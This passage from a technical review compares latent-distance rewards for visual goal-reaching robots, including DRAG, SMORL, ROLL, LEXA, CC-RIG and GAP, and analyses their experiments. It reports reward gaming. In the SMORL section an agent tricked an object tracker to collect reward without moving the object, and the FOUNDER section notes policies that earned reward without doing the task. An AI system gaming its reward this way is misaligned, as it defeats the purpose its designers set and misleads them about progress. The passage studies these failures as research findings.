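Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2025), in *Imagine Beyond!*, concentrate on the images used to fit the encoder. Their method, DRAG, applies distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to do well on the worst case among data distributions close to the one it has. An opponent chooses a weight rᵢ for each image, with an average of 1, to maximise

(1/N) Σᵢ rᵢ (ℓᵢ − λ log rᵢ)

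Here *N* is the number of images and ℓᵢ is the model's loss on image *i*. The β-VAE then trains on the weighted images. A small λ lets the opponent put much more weight on the worst-modelled images, while a very large λ pushes all the weights towards 1, which gives ordinary RIG.

The opponent's best weights are proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/λ). If the loss is the negative log density, this becomes p_φ(xᵢ)^(−1/λ), which is Skew-Fit's weighting with α = −1/λ. Skew-Fit is therefore a special case in which the formula directly gives each image its own weight.

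Castanet and colleagues argue that such weights are unstable, because a small change in the β-VAE can change them abruptly. DRAG computes the weights with a second neural network, which learns much more slowly than the encoder and tends to give similar images similar weights. The policy also receives latents from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, so the meaning of its inputs changes gradually.

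The DRAG experiments used four simulated mazes, seen from above, and a simulated robot arm that starts between brick walls. RIG, Skew-Fit and DRAG all drew goals from the β-VAE's prior and differed only in how they weighted the encoder's training images. This version of Skew-Fit is narrower than the original, which usually took its goals from the reweighted memory. The score was success coverage, the share of test goals across the whole space that the agent reached, measured in true positions.

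RIG's coverage levelled off early. In one maze, RIG got stuck at the first U-turn, and its encoder never learned a useful representation of the area beyond. Skew-Fit often got further, but its results varied a lot between runs. DRAG was steadier and averaged about 80% coverage across the environments. More accurate density estimates did not improve coverage for either Skew-Fit or DRAG, which supports the explanation that DRAG's advantage comes from smoother weights. Anyone repeating the work will have to work out which λ to use, because the paper lists 0.01 in its settings but reports the best results for values between 10 and 100.

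The reward in these tests was 1 when the latent distance fell below a threshold and 0 otherwise, so the distance had to identify a finished task but not rank states further away. Castanet and colleagues warn that Euclidean latent distance often misrepresents the layout of an environment and can mislead an agent when used as a graded reward. High coverage in a maze is therefore not evidence that the latent distance decreases along the route to the goal.

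They also kept RIG's ordinary encoder training and added four methods of selecting goals. Even the best combination stayed below 60% coverage, because all four methods chose among latents sampled from the prior, and in RIG's latent space almost none of those corresponded to unexplored parts of the maze. With DRAG's encoder, favouring rare goals did not help further, but favouring goals the agent had about an even chance of reaching did.

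## SMORL: small objects that an autoencoder's distance neglects

A robot can practise on well-chosen goals and still ignore an object that covers only a few pixels. As with RIG, the encoder may leave the object out of the latent, or what it records about the object may have little effect on the latent distance. *Self-supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-centric Representations* (Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius, 2020) addresses both problems with SMORL (self-supervised multi-object reinforcement learning), which gives each object its own latent.

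### What the latent leaves out

A puck of 4 by 4 pixels in an image of 48 by 48 covers 16 of 2,304 pixels, or 0.7%. If the puck differs from the table by 90 brightness levels and the decoder draws bare table in its place, the squared errors add up to 16 × 90² = 129,600. An error of 7.5 levels on each of the other 2,288 pixels gives almost the same total, 128,700. Training can therefore reduce the loss about as much by slightly improving the rest of the image as by drawing the puck. In a β-VAE, recording the puck's position also increases the penalty term, so if β is large enough, leaving the puck out gives the lowest loss.

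An object's share of the pixels only roughly indicates how well the latent records it. A table that never changes takes up no room in the latent, because the decoder can draw the same table every time. The puck competes for room with whatever else varies between images, such as the arm or other pucks. This may be why the β-VAE in the earlier correlation test recorded a single object fairly well but not the relevant one among three.

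*Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) tests a trained agent on a game with a very small ball, replacing the real frames with reconstructions. The agent scored much lower with reconstructions from an ordinary VAE, which mostly failed to capture the ball, than with those from a model whose loss gave extra weight to the regions that most affected the agent's choices. *Dreaming* (2020) calls the same failure "object vanishing", and *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still lists it as a weakness of reconstruction.

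### A small weight in the distance

Now suppose the encoder does record the puck, but imprecisely. The β-VAE's penalty pulls the latents of the whole dataset towards a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension. When they match it, the variance of the encoder's means and the average of its own variance σ² add up to 1:

Var(μ) + E[σ²] = 1

RIG measures distances between the means. If one dimension records the arm's position precisely, with σ = 0.05, and another records the puck's position imprecisely, with σ = 0.95, the means have a standard deviation of about 1 in the first dimension but only 0.31 in the second. So the less precisely the encoder records an object's position, the closer together it places the object's different positions.

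Let the arm and the puck both vary along the table with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and let each of the two dimensions change in proportion to one of these positions. The latent distances to the goal are then:

| State | Arm error | Puck error | Latent distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arm right, puck wrong | 0 cm | 10 cm | 0.31 |
| Arm wrong, puck right | 10 cm | 0 cm | 1.00 |
| Both wrong | 10 cm | 10 cm | 1.05 |

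If the task is to move the puck, the first state is a failure and the second is a success, yet the first is less than a third as far from the goal in latent space. The puck would have to be 32 cm out of place to add as much distance as a 10 cm error in the arm's position. Cosine distance would not remove the imbalance, because the arm would still affect the latent's direction more than the puck would.

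The first state can also be a false minimum, like the position at the wall in the earlier example. To move the puck to its goal position, the robot has to move its arm out of place, which raises the distance at first, so it may keep its arm where it is and leave the puck in the wrong place.

In *ROLL*, Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) observed this outcome in simulation. They added hurdles to the puck-pushing task and gave Skew-Fit-trained policies goal images in which the arm and the puck were in different places. The policies aligned the arm, but not the puck, with the goal image.

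ROLL computes its reward with a second encoder, which receives images without the background or the robot. To remove both, Wang and colleagues recorded 2,000 images of the robot moving in an empty scene, then used them to model the background and train a network that recognises the robot. Whatever remains in a new image must be an object. In all five of their tasks, distance in this encoder's latent space followed the object's true distance to its goal much more closely than the whole-scene distance did. ROLL's policies also placed objects better than Skew-Fit's in four of the tasks, and did about equally well in door opening. The better results may not be due to the reward alone, because ROLL also draws its practice goals from the object-only encoder, but the comparison of distances tests the reward separately.

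### One latent per object

ROLL still describes all the objects together in a single latent. SMORL separates them with SCALOR, a model that represents each video frame as a background plus a set of objects. For each object it detects, SCALOR produces a vector *w* for appearance and a vector *p* for position and size in the image. SCALOR also learns by reconstructing images, so it can miss a small object. But once it detects one, it gives the position as a pair of coordinates, which change about as much when a puck moves 10 cm as when a much larger object does.

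During training, SMORL sets goals for one object at a time. It picks an object from the first image of the episode, keeps its appearance vector as *w_g*, and draws a new position *p_g* from a distribution fitted to earlier images. To compute the reward, it finds the object *k* in the current view whose appearance is closest to the goal's:

k = argminᵢ ‖wᵢ − w_g‖,  r = −‖p_k − p_g‖

If even the closest appearance differs by more than a set threshold, the agent receives a fixed penalty instead.

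Suppose the threshold is 1.2 and three detected objects differ from the goal object in appearance by 0.1, 2.4 and 3.0. SMORL selects the first. If that object is at (0.3, 0.1), its target is at (0.6, 0.5) and its size matches the goal, the reward is −0.5, wherever the arm and the other objects are. If the arm then hides the object, the closest remaining match differs by 2.4, which is above the threshold, so the agent receives the penalty. The penalty has to be larger than the distances the agent usually faces, or the agent could get a higher reward by hiding the object than by leaving it in view.

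After training, SCALOR turns a goal image into a list of single-object goals. The policy works on one goal for a fixed number of steps, then moves on to the next unsolved goal. It repeats the list until every object is close enough to its target or time runs out. SCALOR also detects the arm, so the arm's position can be on the list, but that position doesn't affect the reward for a puck.

Zadaianchuk and colleagues first tried to identify objects with SCALOR's built-in tracker, which gives each object a number and keeps it from frame to frame. The agent learned to hold the arm directly above an object until the tracker transferred the object's number to the arm. It could then collect the reward by moving the arm to the target and leaving the object behind. To avoid this, the researchers switched to matching objects by appearance.

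### Results against RIG and Skew-Fit

The image-based tests used a simulated Sawyer arm with one or two pucks, and the score was the pucks' average final distance from their targets. SMORL did about as well as the better of RIG and Skew-Fit when the pucks always started in the same places, and significantly better than both when they started in random places. In a longer run with two randomly placed pucks, RIG showed no progress after a million steps, while SMORL was still improving.

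SMORL also has an easier problem because it places one object at a time. Zadaianchuk and colleagues measured the benefit by giving agents the true coordinates instead of images. An ordinary agent that had to place all the objects at once did about as well as SMORL with two objects, but with three or four it failed to rearrange any of them, while SMORL still could. Placing one object at a time therefore made little difference with two pucks, and SMORL's lead in the image tests probably owes more to SCALOR's latents. Those latents supply the policy's input, the practice goals and the reward, so the tests don't isolate the distance's contribution.

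SMORL remained well behind an agent that had the true coordinates. Zadaianchuk and colleagues suspect hidden objects, false detections and errors in matching.

### When objects are hidden, alike or in each other's way

If SCALOR misses an object in the goal image, that object never becomes a goal. SCALOR also falsely detected objects in some patches of bare table.

To measure the effect of hiding an object, Wang and colleagues removed 85% of a puck's pixels. The position implied by the latent of that single image was wrong by 3.1 cm on average. A network with a memory of earlier frames reduced the error to 2.2 cm, and training it to produce the same latents with and without the missing pixels reduced the error to about 1 cm.

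Matching by appearance is unreliable when objects are identical. If one of two identical pucks is 2 cm from the target and the other is 20 cm away, tiny differences in their appearance vectors determine which puck's distance sets the reward. The reward can then change tenfold from one step to the next while neither puck moves.

*Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels* (Haramati, Daniel and Tamar, 2024) compares whole sets of objects instead. Its encoder describes an image as a set of particles, which resemble keypoints and carry a position, a size and an appearance. The reward is based on the Chamfer distance, which averages the distance from each item in one set to the nearest item in the other, so two identical pucks can swap places without changing it. With the plain Chamfer distance, several pucks can crowd around one target and all count as close to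 it, so Haramati and colleagues adjust the weights of items that share a match. Policies trained on this reward still did worse than those trained on true positions.

Even perfect distances for single objects can mislead an agent when the order of the moves matters. In one test by Haramati and colleagues, a robot had to move two cubes into a corridor one cube wide and could not pull a cube back out. If the cube that belongs at the front goes in first, its distance to its goal may fall to zero, but it blocks the other cube from reaching the rear. SMORL goes through its list without considering such dependencies, and it did much worse on this test than a policy that considers all the objects together.

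The same weakness appeared when three cubes had to end up side by side. SMORL succeeded in 71.6% of trials, compared with 96.3% for the other policy. Both had the true coordinates and learned from rewards based on them, so errors in an encoder or its distance cannot explain the gap.

### Object-based goals in 2026

Recent methods often divide an image into slots, a fixed number of vectors that each represent one part of the scene. In *Slot-MPC*, Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke (2026) use a planner that minimises the distance between predicted slots and those of the goal image. They encode the goal image as four slots, pair these with the predicted slots so that the total distance is as small as possible, and add up the squared distances. Every slot has 128 numbers, so a small object's slot is as large as the robot arm's. When they instead compared the image areas that the slots covered,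 the background and large objects again received more weight, and success in stacking blocks fell from 42% to 30%.

However, the slot distance contributed little to the overall success rate. The planner started from actions suggested by a policy trained on expert demonstrations. That policy alone stacked the blocks in 36% of trials, while the planner never stacked them without the policy's suggestions. On two easier tasks, adding planning to the policy did not raise the success rate.

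Slots can also lose small objects. Goswami, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Object-Centric World Models and Diffusion Policy*, built slots from DINOv2, a frozen encoder that describes an image patch by patch. Small cubes covered so few patches that they often ended up in the same slot as the robot or the background. Goswami and colleagues corrected this by training the slots with object outlines from SAM2, a segmentation model. Their planner leaves the robot and background out of the cost and works on one object after another. They compared it with a version whose cost used the embedding of the whole image, in a task with three cubes:

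| Planner's cost | At least one cube placed | At least two | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole image | 74% | 26% | 3% |
| Objects only | 93% | 71% | 29% |

Some cubes started near their targets, so the last column is the most informative. In another task, where the robot had to press a button to unlock a drawer or window before moving it, the object cost hardly helped (20% against 17%).

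*Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion* (Haramati, Qi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the particles but replaces the fixed distance with a learned value function. The system proposes intermediate goals, many of which move only one or a few objects, and discards those that the value function estimates the policy can't reach. It then chooses the remaining goal with the highest estimated value for reaching the final goal. On the hardest task, this raised the success rate by more than 150% over the same agent without intermediate goals.

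Like the other three 2026 studies, *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) used simulated tasks. It trained world models on slots from successive stages of one encoder's training, with the same planner throughout. In a task with a T-shaped block, planning success rose as the slots separated the objects more cleanly (correlation 0.96), then levelled off. Later stages may have improved the slots in other ways, so the correlation does not prove that cleaner separation caused the rise in success. In a task with a cube, success levelled off early. Nazirjonov and colleagues warn that the usual scores for slot quality are less informative when the object that matters is small, so a good score does not guarantee that the slots have captured it.

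## LEXA: cosine distance against a count of time steps

Giving each object its own latent is one way to stop the robot's arm from dominating the distance. Another is to keep one latent for the whole scene but measure distance in time steps, so that two views are close if the agent can get from one to the other in a few steps. In 2021, Mendonca and colleagues built LEXA (Latent Explorer Achiever), an agent that can learn from either a cosine distance or a learned count of time steps. They tested both versions in four simulated environments, and each distance was clearly better in two.

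### How LEXA learns

LEXA's encoder is part of a world model. It turns the camera image x_t into a latent e_t, which the model combines with the previous state and action to form a model state s_t. This state includes a memory of earlier steps. A decoder tries to rebuild the image from s_t, and training maximises, summed over time,

E[ log p(x_t | s_t) ] − D_KL( q(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, e_t) ‖ p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) )

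The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, as in RIG. In the second, q is the model's estimate of the state given the image, and p is its prediction without the image. RIG pulled q towards a fixed Gaussian, but LEXA pulls q and p together, so that states become predictable. The model can then predict future states without new images, and LEXA trains two policies on these imagined rollouts.

The explorer policy seeks situations that the model cannot yet predict. LEXA trains an ensemble of K networks to predict the next state. They start from different random weights, so they tend to disagree about situations that their training data don't cover. The explorer's reward is the variance of their predictions, averaged over the N dimensions of the state:

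r_explore = (1/N) Σₙ Var_k[ f(s_t, θ_k) ]ₙ

If three networks predict 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for one dimension of a state, the variance is 0.007. If they predict 0, 1 and 2 for another state, the variance is 0.67, so the explorer gets a larger reward for going to the second state. Unlike Skew-Fit, the explorer can plan to reach states that no recorded image shows.

Ensemble disagreement is still a competitive exploration reward. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 such rewards by how well the resulting world models supported new tasks. Disagreement was among the best on simulated control tasks where the agent received joint readings. Plain prediction error did especially well in a game with image input.

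LEXA trains the achiever policy to reach goal images by picking a stored image as the goal, running the achiever forward in imagination and rewarding it for getting close. LEXA can imagine a fresh attempt at any goal, so it doesn't need RIG's relabelling. The explorer and achiever also take equal turns in the actual environment, and the images they collect go into the memory that trains the world model and supplies goals.

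### The two rewards

LEXA's cosine reward is 1 minus the cosine distance between s_t and s_g, the model state it infers from the goal image.

For the temporal reward, LEXA trains another network, d, on pairs of states from the achiever's imagined rollouts. If the second state comes k steps after the first, the network learns to output k/H, where H is the length of the rollout:

d(ê_t, ê_{t+k}) ≈ k/H,  r_temp = −d(ê_t, e_g)

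Here ê_t is the image latent that the model predicts from s_t. With H = 15, two states six steps apart get a target of 0.4. One in ten training pairs comes from two different trajectories and gets the maximum target of 1, because otherwise the network would never learn from images more than one rollout length apart.

The step count depends on the achiever's current skill. If the achiever takes a roundabout route, the network learns the length of that route. The estimate should approach the length of the shortest route as the achiever improves.

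The comparison is nearly controlled, but the two versions differ in more than the distance formula. The cosine reward compares model states, which include memory, although a single goal image has no history. The temporal reward compares image latents, which Mendonca and colleagues chose because they exclude that memory. The two versions also collect different data. An achiever that learns to move objects adds more images of moved objects to the world model's training set, so a better reward can also improve the encoder.

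### Results on the goal-image benchmark

Mendonca and colleagues introduced a benchmark that they say has 40 goal images, although their counts for the separate environments add up to 44. In RoboYoga, a two-legged walker or a four-legged robot has to adopt a pose, such as lying down or balancing. In RoboBins, a Sawyer arm has to reach a position or move one or two blocks. In RoboKitchen, another arm has to operate one or two items, such as a kettle, a light switch or a cabinet.

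| Environment | Goal images | Success with cosine distance | Success with temporal distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoboYoga Walker | 12 | 73.06% | 36.72% |
| RoboYoga Quadruped | 12 | 56.11% | 31.39% |
| RoboBins | 8 | 45.83% | 69.44% |
| RoboKitchen | 12 | 6.02% | 37.50% |

These are success rates at the last step of an episode, from three training runs per method. The gaps range from 24 to 36 percentage points, but three runs is a small number, and the averages don't show the large differences between tasks.

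Dynamical distance learning (DDL), an older method, also uses a learned temporal distance but has no separate explorer, so comparing it with LEXA helps separate the effect of the distance from that of exploration. On Walker, DDL succeeded in 40% of trials, close to LEXA's 37% with its temporal distance and far below its 73% with the cosine distance. Better exploration therefore did little for the average on Walker when the distance was temporal. DDL never succeeded in RoboKitchen, and it succeeded in 35% of trials in RoboBins, less than LEXA with the cosine distance. So a temporal distance helped the agent little in moving objects when it explored poorly.

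### The controllability explanation

Mendonca and colleagues attribute the reversal to how much of the image the agent controls directly. In RoboYoga, only the robot has to change, so matching the image means matching the pose. The cosine distance can guide the agent from the start of training, while the temporal distance has to be learned from scratch.

A cosine distance compares the entire goal image, including the arm and any objects in the scene. The arm is easy to match but the objects are not, so the agent gets most of the available reward by moving its arm into place. A temporal distance gives little weight to the arm because the robot can correct the arm's position in a few steps.

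Suppose the first two numbers of a latent describe the arm and the third describes a kettle, and the goal is (3, 4, 1). State A, with the arm in place and the kettle in the wrong place, is (3, 4, −1). State B, with the kettle in place and the arm out of place, is (5, 0, 1). Suppose also that the agent needs 12 steps to finish from A and 3 from B, and that H is 15. The rewards are then:

| State | Cosine reward | Temporal reward |
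| --- | --- | --- |
| A: arm right, kettle wrong | 0.92 | −0.80 |
| B: kettle right, arm wrong | 0.62 | −0.20 |

Over a 150-step episode without discounting, an agent that stays in state A collects a total cosine reward of 138. If it spends 12 steps moving the kettle, receiving 0.62 per step for the first 11, it collects 146. Moving the kettle earns only about 5% more, and the agent has to go through 11 steps of lower reward to discover this. Under an accurate temporal reward, the total is −120 for staying in A and about −4 for moving the kettle.

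### Checking it against the separate tasks

RoboBins gives the fairest test of the explanation, because its tasks share a robot, a scene and an episode length. The cosine version worked on the simple goals. It fell short mainly on the three tasks with two blocks, where the robot had the most to change besides its own arm. Only the temporal version made progress on every goal. The explanation predicts this pattern, but moving two blocks also takes more steps and is harder to discover by exploration. The results can't separate those difficulties from the difficulty of controlling the blocks.

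In RoboKitchen, the temporal version made progress on four of the six basic tasks and on some combinations, such as moving the kettle and opening a cabinet. Mendonca and colleagues attribute the larger gap here partly to there being more objects, which are also less clearly visible than the blocks. This cause is different from controllability, since a light switch that the robot could flip instantly could still have little effect on a cosine distance because it covers few pixels.

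Success rates also don't show whether the cosine agent failed in the way the explanation describes, with its arm in place and the objects untouched. In the ROLL experiments described earlier, policies trained on a Euclidean latent distance did fail this way. But an agent can fail this way without using a whole-image distance. Mendonca and colleagues also tested DIAYN, which rewards an agent for learning skills that a second network can tell apart. On pushing tasks, the DIAYN agent also matched only the arm, even when LEXA's explorer supplied its data.

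The environments differ in several other ways that could contribute to the reversal:

- **Scoring.** RoboYoga scores the joint that is furthest from the goal pose. RoboKitchen scores only the objects, and disturbing any other object counts as a failure. An agent that matches its arm to the goal image gets no credit for it in the kitchen, although the picture shows the arm too.
- **Episode length.** RoboYoga episodes last 1,000 steps, and those in the other two last 150.
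- **Exploration.** A robot in RoboYoga can practise changing its pose from the first step, but an arm has to find an object before it can learn to move it.

The scoring may also put the temporal distance at a disadvantage in RoboYoga. If one joint is slightly wrong, the robot may be only a step or two from the exact pose. The temporal distance is then nearly zero and gives little incentive to correct the joint, but the attempt still counts as a failure. Mendonca and colleagues did not test this.

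A single LEXA agent was also trained on several environments at once. It made progress on tasks from the kitchen, the bins and Walker with the temporal distance, but made none in the kitchen with the cosine distance. The temporal distance was the safer choice for an agent that has to use one distance everywhere.

### A later comparison with a different pattern

*FOUNDER* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) repeated part of the comparison in a system that takes its goals from text or video. The system learns to map the text or video to a state in a world model, then trains a policy to reach that state using a temporal distance like LEXA's. It trains only on existing recordings, so the agent does not explore.

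They found that cosine similarity often failed, particularly in locomotion, because the policy found ways to earn reward without doing the task. They also tested FOUNDER without its temporal distance, and they ran GenRL, an earlier method that matches behaviour to a prompt step by step, with and without one. Averaging their normalised scores over three groups of tasks gives:

| System | Standing (4 tasks) | Walking, running or flipping (10 tasks) | Kitchen (5 tasks) |
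| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FOUNDER without temporal distance | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| FOUNDER | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| GenRL | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| GenRL with temporal distance | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.72 |

In GenRL, as in LEXA, the temporal distance helped in the kitchen and hurt in locomotion. FOUNDER's temporal distance made almost no difference in the kitchen on average, but more than tripled the score for the locomotion tasks of walking, running and flipping.

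The controllability explanation therefore doesn't cover every case. Whether the goal is a pose or a movement probably matters too. A robot standing still can resemble one moment of a stride, which may earn it a high cosine reward even though it is several time steps away from walking. LEXA's experiments didn't test this, because all the RoboYoga goals are poses. FOUNDER's kitchen results also suggest that a reward without temporal distance can be adequate for moving objects when the agent doesn't have to discover how to move them. That is only one possible reason, because the two systems also specify their goals differently.

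### What later agents use

LEXA's temporal distance has become a common reward for goal-reaching agents with world models. Duan, Mao and Zhu (2024) used it for both their own agent and their baseline in *Learning World Models for Unconstrained Goal Navigation*, and *Exploring the Edges of Latent State Clusters for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same reward. FOUNDER adopted it in 2025. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) favours temporal distance over Euclidean and cosine measures, on the grounds that it better reflects progress towards the goal.

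*Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (Duan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the temporal reward in an agent that practises intermediate goals from expert demonstrations. The image-based version still needs a pixel distance to choose the next goal, which it does using counts of the demonstration frames the agent has reached. A frame counts as reached when the mean squared error between it and the current view falls below a threshold. The experiments vary how the agent picks goals and explores, so they provide no new evidence on whether a temporal reward beats a cosine one.

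Some recent agents do not use a distance. *Dream to Remember* (2026) trains a robot policy to follow instructions inside a world model, with reward from a success classifier that predicts whether an imagined state completes the task. An imagined attempt ends once the classifier's confidence exceeds 0.90, so the policy cannot keep collecting reward after finishing the task. Keller and colleagues still use LEXA's kitchen, but with task rewards instead of goal images.

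## CC-RIG and Goal-Aware Prediction: changing scenes, backgrounds and viewpoints

In LEXA's kitchen, the robot's own arm reduced the objects' relative influence on the latent distance. Outside a simulator, many other things can have the same effect, because a goal image records everything in view. The puck's colour may change between episodes, a person may walk past in the background during an episode, or someone may knock the camera after taking the goal image, so that every object appears in a slightly different place. Any of these changes can raise the latent distance without undoing progress on the task, but they cause different errors and need different remedies.

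### What an irrelevant mismatch does to the distance

Split the difference between the current latent and the goal latent into two parts. Let *a* be the length of the part that concerns the task, and *B* the length of everything else. If the two parts are orthogonal (at right angles), Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖z − z_g‖ = √(a² + B²)

Correcting a task mismatch of 2 lowers the distance by 2 when B is 0. When B is 10, it lowers the distance from about 10.2 to 10, so the reward improves by only about 0.2.

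If B stays at 10, the state with the smaller task mismatch still has the smaller distance, so a planner that compares final distances would choose the same actions. B affects rewards more because they add up over time. In the earlier example of the agent at a wall, the distances summed to 40 for standing still for 20 steps and 22 for taking the detour. With B = 10 at every step, the totals become 203.96 and 203.85, so the detour's advantage shrinks from 18 to 0.11. An agent rewarded only when the distance falls below 1 would never earn a reward.

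A varying B can reverse the ranking itself:

| State | a | B | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfinished | 2 | 10 | 10.198 |
| Finished | 0 | 10 | 10.000 |
| Finished, background slightly different | 0 | 10.2 | 10.200 |
| Unfinished, background closer to the goal image | 2 | 9 | 9.220 |

The finished state in the third row scores slightly worse than the unfinished one in the first, although the background has drifted by only 0.2. Random drift averages out slowly in training. If it has a standard deviation of 1, the agent needs about 25 independent samples of a state's reward to reduce the noise in the average to 0.2, which is as large as the entire reward gained by finishing the task.

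Averaging doesn't help if the agent can influence B. Suppose it can reduce B from 10 to 9 by turning a wrist-mounted camera or blocking part of the view. That improves the reward by 0.98, almost five times as much as finishing the task would, so training favours changing the view over finishing the task.

A shifted camera causes a different problem because its effect is not orthogonal to the task. Suppose the encoder records where the puck appears in the image, and the shift makes everything appear 3 cm further left. The latent distance to the goal image is then smallest when the puck is 3 cm to the right of its target, and this error remains even if the camera doesn't move again.

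### CC-RIG: separating the scene from what changes in it

Changing scenes make RIG's problem with unreachable goals worse. If the puck has a random colour in each episode, the β-VAE has to encode colour as well as position, and an imagined goal may contain a red puck when only a blue one is on the table. The colour mismatch is constant during the episode, so latent distance might still rank states correctly, but the robot spends the episode practising for a goal it cannot reach.

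*Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* addresses this with context-conditioned RIG, or CC-RIG. One encoder turns the first image of an episode, s₀, into a context vector z_c. Another describes each later image s_t with a latent z_t, taking the context into account, and a decoder rebuilds s_t from z_t and z_c together. Training minimises

−E[ log p(s_t | z_t, z_c) ] + β · D_KL( q(z_t | s_t, z_c) ‖ p(z) ) − log p(s₀ | z_c)

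(The paper prints a plus sign before the last term, apparently by mistake, since minimising the loss would then make the reconstruction of the first image worse.)

The penalty in the middle applies only to z_t, not to the context vector. The model therefore minimizes its loss by storing the puck's colour, the table and the lighting in the context vector, and only what changes during the episode, such as the puck's position, in z_t.

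CC-RIG then attaches the same context to the current latent and to the goal latent, and the context cancels out of the reward:

−‖(z_t, z_c) − (z_g, z_c)‖ = −‖z_t − z_g‖

To imagine a goal, the robot samples a new z_g and keeps the context of the current scene, so a blue puck stays blue. Relabelled goals keep their context in the same way.

CC-RIG separates what changes during an episode from what stays fixed, but some of those changes are outside the robot's control. If a curtain moves in a draught, for example, the encoder is trained to record it in z_t, just as it records the puck. CC-RIG therefore helps with scenes that differ between episodes, but not with backgrounds that move during one.

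In a simulated pushing task with randomly coloured pucks, CC-RIG performed nearly as well as an agent that had the true positions, while RIG never improved on its initial random policy. The result was similar in a navigation task with 15 arrangements of walls, although CC-RIG needed more practice.

A physical Sawyer arm then learned to push 20 different objects, one at a time, from about three hours of recorded random movement and a little further practice. To cope with light that changed over the day, the researchers altered the colours of the first and later images in each training pair, which taught the encoder to treat brightness as context. They compared where the objects ended up in four ways:

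| Average gap between final state and goal | RIG | CC-RIG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance in CC-RIG's latent space | 2.37 | 1.66 |
| Distance in RIG's latent space | 2.41 | 2.17 |
| Object's position in the image | 93.9 pixels | 56.8 pixels |
| Object's position in the bin (median) | 17.1 cm | 14.0 cm |

The physical measurement covers only 10 attempts per method and the results vary widely (standard deviations of 8.2 and 6.9 cm), so a 3 cm gap could easily be due to chance. The image measurement is stronger evidence because it uses hand-marked object centres from 40 attempts per method, and its gap is more than four times its standard error.

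In the table, CC-RIG's latent distance shows a clear difference between the methods, as the hand-marked positions do, but RIG's latent distance shows almost none. Each policy was trained to reduce its own distance, which gives it an advantage on that row, yet RIG did no better than CC-RIG even on RIG's own distance. RIG's latent distance was apparently a poor guide to object position once the objects varied. The practice goals changed too, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement in behaviour came from the better distance.

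CC-RIG also pushed objects it had never seen, with a median error of 11.5 cm over 10 attempts.

### Which changes to a scene do harm

The size of a visual change poorly predicts how much it will disturb an agent. In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026) trained eight types of agent to find a named object, such as a bed, in simulated houses. They then changed one visual feature at a time while keeping the floor plan, object positions and starting points the same. New wall, floor and ceiling surfaces lowered average success from 0.94 to 0.66. New lighting lowered it only to 0.92, and added clutter made no difference.

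The success rate of one agent, which learned its vision from scratch, fell from 0.94 to 0.58 when a different-looking object of the same kind replaced its target. That replacement shifted the image's colours by about one grey level on average, whereas new lighting shifted them by about five and did not affect the agent's success rate.

These agents received the name of their goal, not a goal image, so the study doesn't measure latent distance. But it does show that B can't be estimated from how different two images look. The most robust agent planned with features from DINOv2, the frozen encoder mentioned earlier. It reached 0.83 with all the changes combined, compared with 0.99 in its training house, and changes to surfaces again caused most of the drop.

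### Goal-Aware Prediction: modelling only the difference

Visual variety also makes prediction harder for a world model. A model that has to predict every object on a cluttered table may make poor predictions about the one that matters. *Goal-Aware Prediction* (GAP; Nair, Savarese and Finn, 2020) addresses this by giving the encoder the current image and the goal image together and training the decoder to reconstruct only the difference between them, s_g − s_t. Anything that looks the same in both images cancels out, so the model doesn't need to represent it.

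GAP learns from recordings of random movement, which it cuts into 30-step segments. It treats the last image of each segment as the goal. The model learns to predict how the latent changes with each action, while the decoder reconstructs the remaining difference from the goal image at each future step.

To plan, GAP encodes the current image with the goal image to get z_t, and the goal image with itself to get z_g. The latent z_g therefore stands for "no difference left". The planner searches for the actions that minimise

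Σ_h ‖z_{t+h} − z_g‖²

over the next 15 steps. An unchanged table or a block that is already in place should add little to this cost.

Nair, Savarese and Finn also give a theoretical reason to expect better plans. Let c₁ be the true cost of the best action sequence and c_i the true cost of another. The planner picks a sequence within ε of the best if its error is below ε on the best sequence and below (c_i − c₁) − ε on every sequence that costs more than c₁ + ε. For example, if the best cost is 1 and ε is 0.5, the error must be below 0.5 on a sequence with a true cost of 2, but only below 8.5 on one with a true cost of 10. The model can therefore make large errors on bad plans, provided it is accurate on good ones.

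In a simulated block-pushing task, GAP had the highest average error of the models compared over 1,000 random action sequences, but by far the lowest on the 10 sequences that came closest to the goal.

In the planning tests, a simulated arm had to push one block, push two blocks, or open or close a door with other objects around. GAP beat an ordinary latent model, a model trained to predict actions, and RIG, with a success rate 10 to 20 percentage points higher on three of the four tasks. Removing either the goal input or the difference target usually made GAP worse. These results support the overall design but don't show whether more accurate predictions or a better distance produced the gain, because both come from the same latent.

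On recordings from real robots, adding GAP to a video model lowered the prediction error on sequences that reached the goal, though no robot acted on these predictions. In one example, the model with GAP tracked a small spoon that the ordinary model did not track. A version that received the goal but predicted whole images did equally well, so the difference target was not necessary on these recordings.

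Like CC-RIG, GAP handles a changed scene because the current image and the goal image share the scene. This doesn't help with movement, because a person who has walked into view since the goal image was taken is part of the difference between the images, and the model has to represent that person. Nair, Savarese and Finn expect moving distractors and changing light to cause problems, and suggest that a human would have to indicate which differences matter. Rewards are one way to indicate this, and bisimulation, the next case, uses them to deal with video backgrounds.

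### Moving backgrounds: learning from the robot's actions

The robot's own commands provide a training signal that requires no human input. Inverse dynamics means predicting which action the robot took from an encoder's latents for two successive images. If the prediction succeeds, the latents must contain something that the action affected.

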